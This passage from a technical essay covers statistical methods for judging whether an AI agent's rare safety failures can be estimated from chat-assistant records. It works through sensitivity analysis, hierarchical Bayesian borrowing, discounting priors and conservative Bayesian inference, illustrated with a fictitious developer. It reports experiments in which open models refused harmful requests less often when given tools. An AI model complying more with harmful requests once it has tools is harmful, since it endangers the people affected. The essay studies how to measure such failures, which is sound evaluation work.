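$$\frac{e^{\eta}p}{e^{\eta}p+1-p}.$$

The result cannot exceed 1. When $p$ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so $e^{\eta}$ nearly equals $G$. For example, tripling the odds of a failure that occurs 100 times per 100,000 gives 299.4 failures per 100,000.

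Researchers cannot estimate $\eta$ from the trial data, so they have to choose a range. In a study of heart surgery, Dahabreh and colleagues considered values from 0 to 1, which they thought allowed for fairly strong selection into the trial. At $\eta=1$ the odds are 2.7 times higher. A developer who copied that range would get at most 90 failures per 100,000 and conclude that the claim was safe. But the heart study compared patients who had joined a trial with patients at the same hospitals who had not, and there is no reason to think that chat and agent use differ by so little.

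Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, trace the error to an unrecorded feature and write it as a product:

$$\text{error}=\text{strength}\times\text{imbalance}.$$

Strength is how much the feature changes the treatment effect or, here, the failure rate. Imbalance is how much more common the feature is in the target than in the source, among cases that otherwise look alike. In the earlier example of vague instructions, the strength was 100 per 100,000 and the imbalance was 0.25, since vague requests rose from half of money requests in chat to three quarters in agent use. Their product is 25 per 100,000, the same increase as before.

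To overturn the claim, an unrecorded feature would have to add about 223 failures per 100,000 money tasks. A feature with an imbalance of 0.25 would need a strength of nearly 900 to do this. No chats have tools and all agent tasks do, so tool access has an imbalance of 1, the largest possible, and would need a strength of only about 223.

The reliability of the answer depends on the limits the developer sets on strength and imbalance. In a simulation by Asiaee and colleagues, the range of possible errors never included the true value when they assumed too little strength, and always included it when they assumed enough.

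### What to compare the tipping point with

To interpret a tipping point of 3, the developer needs to know how large such differences usually are. Researchers often judge this by comparison with a feature they did record. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, did so for a job-training experiment with 16 sites. The programme raised women's earnings in Omaha by about $1,110, and reweighting to match the women at the other 15 sites gave an estimate of $1,360. Huang then left out each recorded feature in turn to see how much the estimate moved. To cancel the effect, an unmeasured feature would have to cause more than twice as much error as leaving out race, the most influential feature, and nearly three times as much as leaving out age. The actual effect at the other sites was $1,250, so the reweighted estimate was close, but not much closer than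 the unweighted one.

The fictitious developer's claim does badly on the same test. If the developer had not recorded the kind of case, its estimate would have been 3.15 instead of 33.1, a factor of 10.5. An unrecorded feature would need less than a third of that influence to break the claim. It is reasonable to expect unrecorded details such as the length of a request to matter less, on the grounds that developers record the most important features first. That reasoning does not apply to tools, which the developer leaves out only because chat has none.

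Direct measurements of tool access are a better yardstick. In the experiment on eight open models, telling the model to act with tools more than tripled failures on harmful requests in seven of them. If such requests account for a share $h$ of the transported rate and tools multiply their failures by $k$, while other failures stay the same, then

$$G=1+h(k-1).$$

With Gemma-4-12B's factor of $k=3.4$, the claim fails if harmful requests cause more than about 84% of failures. With Llama-3.1-8B's factor of 15, it fails if they cause more than about 14%. The developer can estimate $h$ from its chat failures and $k$ from a matched test on its own model, instead of guessing $G$ directly.

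### How much recorded features explain

Researchers can test how well reweighting works when many sites have run the same experiment. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) uses two large projects in which laboratories repeated studies from psychology and other social sciences, following the same procedures as closely as they could. Together, the projects contain 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses.

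For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues treated one site in every pair as the source and the other as the target. They used all the data from the source but only the participants' characteristics from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. From these they calculated a 95% prediction interval for the result at the target site, then checked whether the actual result fell inside it.

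Intervals computed by assuming no difference between sites contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Adjusting for the recorded characteristics, by reweighting or by a doubly robust method, did not fix this. Sometimes the adjusted intervals contained the actual result even less often, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably move the estimates closer to the target result.

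Jin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. In Lu and colleagues' study of welfare-to-work experiments, differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. In Kern and colleagues' study, adjusted estimates were right on average across several sites, but the errors at individual sites could still have been large if they cancelled out. A developer with one agent product cannot rely on errors cancelling.

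Jin and colleagues' more hopeful finding is that recorded differences can indicate how large the unrecorded ones might be. To compare the two, they put both on a standard scale. Let $m(X)$ be the average outcome in the source for cases with features $X$, and let there be $L$ features. For a simple average such as a failure rate, the measures are

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\big(E_{P^*}[X_\ell]-E_P[X_\ell]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_\ell)}},\qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\big|E_{P^*}[Y-m(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_P\big(Y-m(X)\big)}.$$

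Here $t_X$ is how far the features differ on average, and $t_{Y\mid X}$ is the size of the conditional shift, both in standard deviations. Across both projects, $t_{Y\mid X}$ was usually smaller than $t_X$, but this pattern was visible only with suitable standardisation.

A researcher who trusts this pattern can allow for a conditional shift as large as the measured covariate shift. The prediction interval is then the reweighted estimate plus or minus $t_X$ times the standard deviation of $Y-m(X)$. These intervals contained the target result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Intervals that allowed for the worst conditional shift of a given size also reached 95% coverage but were much wider.

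Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ because of many small, independent chance events. These events favour no particular direction, so they should shift unrecorded features about as much as recorded ones. The shift in the recorded features would then indicate roughly how much the unrecorded ones have shifted.

### Whether the pattern extends to agents

Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings like these replication projects, where investigators try to keep conditions the same and differences arise by accident. They warn that the model may not apply if one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. Moving from chat to agents is a much larger deliberate change. The developer adds tools, instructions and permissions to make the product do different things, so the replication projects do not directly support using the pattern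 here.

The matched experiments also contradict this pattern. In them, each model gets the same requests with and without tools, so $t_X$ is zero and the pattern predicts no conditional shift. But all eight open models refused less often with tools. If the differences were accidental, refusals should have risen in some models and fallen in others.

Even if the pattern held, it would not help much with rare failures. In the worked example, with the three kinds of case as features, $t_X$ is about 1.9. A rare yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation far larger than its average, here about 560 per 100,000 against 3.15 per 100,000. The interval would therefore extend about 1,060 per 100,000 above the estimate, to a failure rate of 1.1%. This is well below the worst-case bound of 20%, but 11 times the limit the developer wants to meet.

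The pattern is more plausible between settings that a developer tries to keep alike, such as the same agent in two countries. For the step from chat to agents, the developer could adapt another of Jin and colleagues' methods, which estimates the usual ratio of $t_{Y\mid X}$ to $t_X$ from other hypotheses tested at the same sites. The developer would instead measure the ratio for common failures, such as ignoring a formatting instruction, which would show up in a few hundred agent tasks. To support the limit of 100 per 100,000, the ratio would have to be below about 0.06, and the developer would have to assume that rare, harmful failures shift no more than common ones.

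## Hierarchical Bayesian borrowing from chat to agents

A sensitivity analysis shows how large a difference between chat and agent use would overturn a claim. In Bayesian borrowing, the developer also specifies how probable differences of each size are. The chat record then moves the agent estimate towards the chat rate, and moves it further if the developer considers large differences improbable.

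### Exchangeability and partial pooling

Let $\theta_i$ be the logarithm of the true failure rate in setting $i$, where the settings might be chat, chat with search and several kinds of agent use. Let $y_i$ be the log failure rate the developer observes there, with standard error $s_i$. The usual hierarchical model is

$$y_i\sim N(\theta_i,s_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

The true log rates scatter around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the *between-context spread*. Taking logs turns ratios between failure rates into differences.

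If $\tau$ is zero, every setting has the same failure rate and the developer can pool all the data. If $\tau$ is very large, the other settings provide almost no information about agents. In between, the model does *partial pooling*. Its estimate for each setting is a weighted average of that setting's own data and the other settings' data, and the estimates for settings with the least data move the most.

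The model treats the settings as exchangeable, so swapping their labels before seeing the data would not change any of its probabilities. This is a weaker assumption than equal failure rates, but it still rules out any prior reason to expect agents to fail more often than chat assistants. A difference in case mix is one such reason, and the developer can remove it by reweighting the chat record first. As Wang and colleagues explain, methods that adjust for recorded features before borrowing need the populations to be similar only after accounting for those features. If the developer skips this step, the discount has to account for differences in both case mix and outcomes. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, point out that the standard methods summarize compatibility in one or a few numbers, which cannot cleanly separate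 the two.

### The most a chat record can be worth

A count of $k$ failures has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$, so the log failure rate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its precision, which is one over the variance, is therefore about $k$. Now suppose the developer knows $\mu$ exactly but has no agent data. The agent's log rate has variance $\tau^2$, which is the precision it would get from

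$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\ \text{observed agent failures}.$$

This is a case of a more general limit described in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020). Even infinitely many, infinitely large earlier studies are worth at most $(\sigma/\tau)^2$ observations, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation associated with a single observation. For log failure rates, the natural unit is one failure, and $\sigma$ is 1.

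Knowing $\mu$ exactly requires a great many settings, though, and the developer may have data only from chat. Röver and Friede (2025) work out this case in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*. The chat and agent settings both vary around $\mu$, so the difference between them has variance $2\tau^2$, and a single chat record provides at most as much information as $1/(2\tau^2)$ failures.

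| Spread $\tau$ | 95% range for agent rate ÷ chat rate | Limit for one chat record | Limit for records from many settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 to 1.3 | 50 failures | 100 failures |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 4 | 2 failures | 4 failures |
| 1.0 | 0.06 to 16 | 0.5 failures | 1 failure |
| 1.5 | 0.016 to 64 | 0.2 failures | 0.4 failures |

In the worked example, reweighting left the million chats with about 12 effective failures. At $\tau=0.5$, they provide as much evidence as 1.7 agent failures, and ten million chats would provide as much as 2.0. That is still useful, because at a failure rate of 33.1 per 100,000, the developer would have to grade about 6,000 agent tasks to see two failures.

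Whether this helps depends on the claim. If the reweighted chat rate is exactly 33.1 per 100,000, the agent rate has a 6% chance of exceeding the developer's limit of 100 when $\tau$ is 0.5, and a 30% chance when $\tau$ is 1.5.

### Why one pair of settings cannot reveal the spread

The answer depends heavily on $\tau$, and chat data alone provide no information about it. Röver and Friede show that, with a flat prior on $\mu$, data from a single source do not change the distribution for $\tau$.

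In their medical example, a trial in Alport syndrome, a rare disease, had only 20 patients, so the investigators added observational data on 70 others. With a prior that put most of its weight on values of $\tau$ below 1, the 70 patients counted as about 26 trial patients, and the interval for the treatment effect shrank to 67% of its original width. Halving the prior's scale would have raised that count to 46, and doubling it would have lowered it to 13.

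Adding the agent's own failure rate gives only one difference from which to estimate the spread $\tau$. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly and agents failed three times as often as chat assistants, the 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ would run from 0.35 to 25. The developer would also no longer need $\tau$, since it would already know the agent rate.

Adding more settings reduces the influence of the prior on $\tau$, but slowly. Röver and colleagues note that a flat prior on $\tau$ needs at least three studies to give a valid result. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), replacing a very wide prior on $\tau$ with a narrow one shrank the interval for the overall effect by 18.4% with 9 trials but by only 5.4% with 54. A developer could instead estimate $\tau$ from similar past comparisons, but would need a good number of those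 too. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) reduced a collection of 40 past meta-analyses to the latest 20, 10 and 5, and found that the smaller sets could not rule out large values of $\tau$.

### Settings that come in an order

Suppose the developer has exact failure rates, adjusted for case mix, in three settings: 33 per 100,000 in chat, 40 in chat with search and 80 in supervised coding. The developer wants to predict the rate for unattended work. The estimated spread is 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.9. The predicted rate for unattended work is 47 per 100,000, with an interval from 5 to 480.

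The central prediction looks wrong. The failure rate rose each time the AI gained more autonomy, yet the hierarchical model predicts a lower rate for unattended work than for supervised coding, because its exchangeability assumption ignores the order of the settings. The developer can add a trend to the hierarchical model and treat only the departures from that trend as exchangeable. The prediction then rises to 115 per 100,000, but with three data points the interval runs from 1 to 13,000.

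A better approach may be to treat models, rather than settings, as exchangeable. A developer that has measured both chat and agent failure rates for many earlier models can estimate how much the ratio between them varies. The experiment on eight open models, described earlier, gives a rough idea of this variation: telling a model to act with tools multiplied its failures on harmful test requests by between 2 and about 100. If we assume that chat and agents are exchangeable, ratios of that size imply a $\tau$ of about 1.8, and an unlimited chat record gives as much information about the agent failure rate as 0.15 observed agent failures.

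But all eight ratios were above one, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear. Some methods in Wang and colleagues' review account for a consistent difference like this by adding a shift between source and target. Here the shift is roughly tenfold, and the ratios vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.3 on the log scale. A developer who corrected a ninth model's chat rate by this factor would gain information equivalent to about half a failure, more than three times as much as the same chats provide without the correction. However, the factor comes from harmful test requests and would not suit failures that start with harmless ones.

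Röver and colleagues also repeat rules of thumb from medicine, where values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5 count as "reasonable" and values above 1 as "fairly extreme". These describe how much a treatment's effect varies between trials that compare treated with untreated patients. Raw failure rates involve no such comparison. Wang and colleagues warn that borrowing absolute outcomes can be less robust than borrowing treatment effects, even after adjusting for recorded features. This is another reason to borrow the relative effect of a safety instruction instead of the failure rate.

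Borrowing between similar agents looks more promising. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses each. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in how often runs failed a safety criterion, and the harness for 4.7%. The average failure rate across all runs was 15.7%, and the harnesses with the highest and lowest rates were 3 percentage points apart. This suggests a spread of about 0.1 between harnesses. With that spread, a large record from one harness would be worth tens of failures in another. However, these harness figures are averages over models. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and harness and concluded that safety depends on how the two work together, so a particular model could still behave quite differently in a new harness.

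### Pooling without an explanation

Pearl's complaint about averaging apples and oranges applies here. A hierarchical model would give the same estimate whether the difference came from tools, which the developer could test, or from missing supervision, which the developer could measure separately. The model also always produces an interval, even when a selection diagram would show that the question has no answer. Here the interval's width depends mostly on the prior for $\tau$.

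Pooling is defensible partly because a developer often has to make a decision even when the selection diagram yields no formula. The developer may also have good reason to think that a tenfold difference between chat and agents is less likely than a twofold one, which the diagram cannot express. The interval from pooling at least widens when the developer allows for larger differences.

A developer can combine the two methods by using a diagram to show which parts of the problem to adjust for or measure directly, and $\tau$ to describe the rest. In the split path, for example, the developer would borrow from chat only for the rate of bad decisions, because pooling the harm rates would unnecessarily add differences in supervision to $\tau$.

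### Three ways to discount the chat record

Of the 184 Bayesian methods that Wang and colleagues found, 164 adjust the discount according to how well the source and target data agree, rather than fixing it in advance. Three kinds of prior are especially common.

The *power prior* raises the likelihood of the source data to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1. If $L$ is the likelihood, $r$ the failure rate and $\pi_0$ a vague starting prior, then

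$$\pi(r\mid\text{chat})\propto L(r\mid\text{chat})^{a_0}\,\pi_0(r).$$

If $a_0$ is 1, every chat counts in full, and if it is 0, none do. For a fixed discount, $n$ source records count as about $a_0n$ records, according to *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026). The *normalised* version estimates $a_0$ along with the failure rate.

The *commensurate prior* gives each setting its own rate and centres the agent's on that of chat:

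$$\theta_{\text{agent}}\mid\theta_{\text{chat}}\sim N(\theta_{\text{chat}},v).$$

The variance $v$ has its own prior, and the data can increase it if the two rates disagree.

The *robust meta-analytic-predictive prior* starts from the hierarchical model's prediction for a new setting and mixes in a vague prior, in case the new setting is unlike the others:

$$\pi(\theta_{\text{agent}})=w\,\pi_{\text{MAP}}(\theta_{\text{agent}})+(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\theta_{\text{agent}}).$$

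With a single source and normally distributed estimates, the first two match the hierarchical model exactly when $v=2\tau^2$ and $a_0=1/(1+2\tau^2/s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard error of the chat estimate, so the choice between them matters less than the parameter value the developer chooses.

To see how much that number matters, suppose the developer has 10 million chats with 315 failures and 2,000 agent tasks with 3 failures. The raw rates are 3.15 and 150 per 100,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chats are unweighted. Ignoring the vague starting prior, the power prior gives the estimate

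$$\frac{3+315a_0}{2{,}000+10{,}000{,}000\,a_0}.$$

| Discount $a_0$ | Chats counted | Chat failures counted | Estimated agent failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 315 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 3.15 | 6.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 101 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Even after a discount of 0.01, the chats still outnumber the agent tasks 50 to 1. The agent would have to fail 99 times in 2,000 tasks, or about 5% of the time, before the estimate reached 100 per 100,000. Wang and colleagues note that with a power prior, a large enough source can dominate the result even when it conflicts with the target data.

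A modest-looking spread has a similar effect. At $\tau=0.5$ the matching discount is 0.0063, so the chat record counts as two failures, but these come with 63,000 chats and the estimate is 7.7 per 100,000. If we apply the hierarchical model directly to the counts, without the normal approximation, the most probable log rate corresponds to about 13 per 100,000 at $\tau=0.5$ and about 110 at $\tau=1.5$. The limit of $1/(2\tau^2)$ failures therefore describes how precise the borrowed information is, and does not guarantee that a few agent failures will outweigh it.

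Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, argue that worries about source data overwhelming the target data are largely unwarranted, because the target's own data always keep a minimum weight. In their example, a study of 25 patients borrows from one of 400. With their preferred prior on $\tau$, the small study has a weight of 29% when the two results agree and 63% when they are far apart. But the minimum that holds for every prior is the weight the study would have if $\tau$ were zero. For the developer, that minimum is 3 failures out of 318, or less than 1%, which offers little protection.

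The developer could cap how much the chat record counts. *LEAP* (Alt, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts source records into those that are comparable with the target and those that are not. When the source is larger than the target, it suggests limiting the share treated as comparable so that the source cannot dominate. If the developer counted no more chats than agent tasks, $a_0$ would be 0.0002 and the estimate would be 77 per 100,000.

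Sorting the chat records is attractive because the standard priors discount conversations full of pasted command output as heavily as requests for sonnets. But the developer would need recorded features to tell the groups apart, because with only a single yes-or-no outcome per record, any mixture of failure rates looks the same as one average rate.

### Conflict that goes unnoticed

Adaptive methods are supposed to borrow less when the source and target disagree (*prior-data conflict*). When failures are rare, the agent record usually contains too few of them to reveal any disagreement.

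Suppose the 2,000 agent tasks had produced no failures. If agents failed at the chat rate of 3.15 per 100,000, the chance of this would be 0.94. If they failed at a rate of 50 per 100,000, about sixteen times higher, the chance would still be 0.37. A developer who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end up 72% sure of the lower one. The developer would need about 6,000 tasks to bring the chance of seeing no failures at the higher rate down to 5%.

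Estimating the discount $a_0$ from the data does not help. If the chat record supplies the whole prior, the probability of no failures in 2,000 tasks is 0.94 with $a_0=1$ (full pooling), 0.94 with $a_0=0.01$ and 0.97 with $a_0=0.0001$ (almost no pooling). Because the result is about equally likely in each case, the normalised power prior would give a posterior for $a_0$ close to the developer's prior for it.

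The robust mixture can be worse, depending on its vague component. Suppose the developer puts half the weight on the chat rate and half on a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The table shows how the weight on the chat rate changes with the number of failures in 2,000 agent tasks.

| Agent failures | Observed rate per 100,000 | Weight on the chat rate afterwards |
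|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 50 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 79% |
| 3 | 150 | 7% |

With one failure, the observed agent rate is 16 times the chat rate, yet the mixture assigns a higher probability than before to the two rates being the same. This happens because the uniform prior has a mean failure rate of about half, so the chat-based prior fits almost any realistic record better. Huang and colleagues note that the choice of the vague component materially affects how such priors behave. A developer should spread that component over plausible failure rates, such as 1 to 1,000 per 100,000, and calculate in advance how many failures it would take to reduce the borrowing.

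Three failures in 2,000 agent tasks reveal a conflict with the chat data, because the chance of three or more at the chat rate is about 1 in 25,000. But a fixed discount gives the chat data the same weight despite this conflict, and an agent whose failure rate is only three or four times the chat rate will rarely fail three times in 2,000 tasks.

A developer can also check whether the chat and agent data conflict on more common failures, such as those suggested in the previous section. Disagreement would be a reason to borrow less for rare failures too, but agreement would be weaker evidence in favor of borrowing.

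### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators allow borrowing but require whoever proposes it to justify it. According to Wang and colleagues, the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry, require investigators to show that the source and target populations are relevant to one another in the factors that affect how the disease progresses and how patients respond to treatment. The ICH's 2024 guideline on children, E11A, includes recommendations on Bayesian designs. Chen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has also recommended Bayesian methods in recent guidance, and they quote the agency as accepting "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data".

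None of this establishes how much borrowing is acceptable, and Wang and colleagues found little agreement on that among either statisticians or regulators. Wang and colleagues suggest judging the amount by the consequences of a wrong conclusion, and using only target data when the similarity between source and target remains too uncertain. They also recommend checking a method's error rates by simulation before using it.

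In a drug trial, the main concern is a type I error, concluding that a treatment works when it does not. The developer's equivalent is to declare an agent safe enough when it is not. *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of this risk based on six pairs of drug studies, most of which borrowed from adults to children. Borrowing generally increased power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but it also produced more false positives. To account for the extra false positives, the researchers compared each method with an analysis that used only target data and had the same false-positive rate. The differences in power were usually small, and some adaptive methods did noticeably worse.

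Borrowing improved the accuracy of the estimates when the source and target effects were consistent. As the effects diverged, the improvement disappeared and the intervals could miss the true value much more often than intended. Commensurate priors with well-chosen settings gave the best balance. Methods that first test for a difference, and pool the data if they find none, often did poorly. These methods are especially risky for the developer, because a test for a difference on 2,000 tasks without a failure would nearly always permit pooling.

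The source studies in these simulations were at most six times the size of the target trials. The developer's chat record is 5,000 times the size of its agent record, so errors in the discount matter far more. A developer that still wants to borrow could follow the drug industry's practice and fix the prior before looking at the agent data, then report how often the whole procedure would approve an agent that fails 100, 200 or 500 times per 100,000. The next section covers conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require specifying the full prior.

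### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already use hierarchical models, mainly to combine results from tests of the same general type. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for evaluations with few data points, sometimes fewer than 20. Its statistical model groups questions into subdomains and subdomains into domains, and partly pools the results at each level. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for another. UK AISI's summary of *HiBayES* describes three applications: one model on several benchmarks, two models across subdomains, and several models on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. The GAIA analysis is separate, and none of the three borrows from chat results to estimate how agents behave.

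Later work on agents runs into limits much like $1/\tau^2$. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, consider an agent that attempts each of $M$ tasks $N$ times. If success probabilities vary between tasks with variance $\tau_{\text{task}}^2$, and the average variance of a single attempt is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the overall success rate is

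$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau_{\text{task}}^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right).$$

More attempts at the same tasks shrink only the second term, and shrinking the first requires new tasks. Similarly, collecting more chats does not reduce the difference between chat and agents.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the same reasoning to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They asked whether a ranking would stay the same under new conditions, and scored its reliability from 0 to 1. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was at least 0.94 (to two decimal places). For the models themselves, across scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. If $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and $n_A$ is the number of scaffolds, then unlimited tasks can raise the reliability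 of a benchmark's model ranking only to

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_A}.$$

With the few scaffolds available, this would have improved reliability by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

These studies measure task success, where failures are common enough to estimate how much results vary between conditions. They combine agent runs only with other agent runs, so they give no value of $\tau$ for the step from chat to agents. Hardy and colleagues' design could provide one if evaluators added chat as a condition, ran the same models in it and scored the same event in every condition. Evaluators could then estimate from data how much the change in failure rate from chat to agent use varies between models. With ten precisely measured models, the 95% interval for the standard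 deviation of that change would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

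## Reliability methods for a system moved to new conditions

A hierarchical model needs a full prior, including a prior on how much settings differ. Engineers who assess reactor controls and self-driving cars face the same problem when a system with a good record moves to new conditions. Some of their methods require the assessor to state only two or three beliefs.

Reliability methods start from the *operational profile*, the distribution of demands and conditions that a system meets in use. A failure rate describes a system under one profile. In an example from *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and 10% resemble the second, the model gets about 87% right. If the proportions are reversed, it gets about 59%.

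*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the profile of an agent open-ended, because an agent can meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. A developer can still estimate the shares of broad kinds of task. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives each share a range instead of a single value. If 3 of the first 10 logged tasks concern money and the prior is given the weight of two more tasks, the estimated share runs from 25% (3 of 12) to 42% (5 of 12). A longer log narrows this range.

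### Proven in use

Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, a component not designed to the standard can still qualify as *proven in use*. This requires enough operating hours, a revision history, fault reporting and data on failures in the field, according to *Proven in use*, a glossary entry by the consultancy exida.

Accounts of the rule differ on how closely the old use must match the new. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes the standard as accepting only experience with an identical system under identical conditions, so any change voids the earlier statistics. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) criticizes the standard's part on software for requiring only "sufficiently similar" use.

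Ladkin illustrates the danger with a hypothetical temperature sensor that has run for 500,000 hours without a dangerous failure. In the old plants, extreme heat was rare and led to a shutdown, which restarted the sensor's software. The new plant reaches those temperatures for a few hours every day and keeps running, so the heat no longer triggers a restart. A replacement chip also raises more errors in the heat, and the software's error log eventually overflows. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although its safety rating allows only one failure in 100,000 hours.

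An agent's long runs could likewise take it into states that short chats never reach.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* concluded from this example that one hour in the old environment counts for as much as a thousand, since neither would have exposed the fault. Salako and colleagues disagree, and think the strict rule discards useful evidence. A small change can radically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is only slightly less relevant. The contributor's argument is sound for faults that the old conditions could not trigger. For other faults, the assessor needs a way to decide how much weight to give the old record.

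### Conservative Bayesian inference

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

Let $b$ be the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding, and let $g$ be a lower rate that the engineers aimed for. The assessor's main belief is that the true rate $r$ is at most $g$ with probability $c$. After $n$ independent trials without a failure,

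$$P(r\le b\mid n)\;\ge\;\frac{c\,(1-g)^n}{c\,(1-g)^n+(1-c)(1-b)^n}.$$

The worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts probability $c$ at $g$, the highest rate that the belief allows, and the rest just above $b$, where the claim is false but a clean record counts as little as possible against that rate.

In the example from Zhao and colleagues, human drivers have 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and the makers of a self-driving car aimed for a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. A classical calculation, which uses no prior belief, gives 275 million.

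The fictitious developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its agent fails at most 100 times per 100,000 tasks. Suppose it aimed for 10 failures per 100,000 and is 80% sure that it succeeded. It then needs about 1,730 agent tasks in a row without a failure, compared with about 3,000 by the rule of three. The smaller, Bayesian figure gives a 95% probability that this agent is safe, given the stated beliefs, while the rule of three ensures that an unsafe agent would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

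The method is conservative only about the prior. It still assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials, although *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends it to trials that may depend on one another. The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the expected failure rate overstates the confidence in a bound.

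### The belief that the new setting is no worse

Salako and colleagues extend the method to a system with a record in setting A that somebody wants to use in setting B. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two unknown failure rates. The assessor now states two main beliefs:

- Each rate meets the goal $g$ with probability $c$.
- The new setting is no worse than the old one, $r_B\le r_A$, with probability $\varphi$.

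Suppose that neither setting has produced a failure, in $n_A$ and $n_B$ trials. Let $L(x,y)=(1-x)^{n_A}(1-y)^{n_B}$, the chance of this record if the rates are $x$ and $y$. When $\varphi$ is greater than $c$ and $c$ is greater than one half, the confidence that $r_B$ is at most $b$ is at least

$$\frac{(\varphi+c-1)\,L(g,g)}{(\varphi+c-1)\,L(g,g)+(1-\varphi)\,L(0,b)+(\varphi-c)\,L(b,b)}.$$

The zero stands for the best rate that is physically possible, which is tiny.

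In one of the paper's examples, a company has tested a car in city A and wants to deploy it in city B. It is 90% sure that the car meets a goal of one fatal accident per 10 billion miles in each city. It is 95% sure that city B is no more dangerous. It wants 95% confidence that the rate in city B is at most one per 100 million miles. The formula gives these requirements:

| Accident-free miles in city A | Accident-free miles needed in city B |
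|---|---|
| City A ignored | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The first 460 million safe miles in city A strengthen the safety case for city B, but further safe miles there weaken it. This happens because the worst prior gives 85% probability to both cities meeting the goal, 5% to both just missing the required bound, and 5% to city A being almost perfectly safe while city B just misses. The remaining 5% is for the car always crashing in city A, which a single safe mile rules out. Safe miles in city A soon eliminate the possibility that both cities miss, but they never count against the possibility that only city B misses, and eventually they count in its favour.

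The company's confidence that city B is no worse than city A also matters. If it is only 80%, less than the company's 90% confidence in the goal, the record from city A does not reduce the testing needed in city B. With 75.5 million miles in city A, the company would need about 88 million in city B, more than if it had ignored city A.

### When the belief holds whatever the old failure rate

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this paradox with a stronger belief, called *unconditional improvement*. The assessor believes with probability $\varphi$ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate. Learning that A is extremely safe then leaves $\varphi$ unchanged. The change from A to B can be in the system or in its environment.

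They prove that as the clean record in setting A grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in B approaches

$$\frac{\varphi\,(1-g)^{n_B}}{\varphi\,(1-g)^{n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n_B}}.$$

This is the formula for a single system with $\varphi$ in place of $c$. Even with an unlimited chat record, the developer would therefore be only as confident that agents meet the goal as that agents are no worse than chat.

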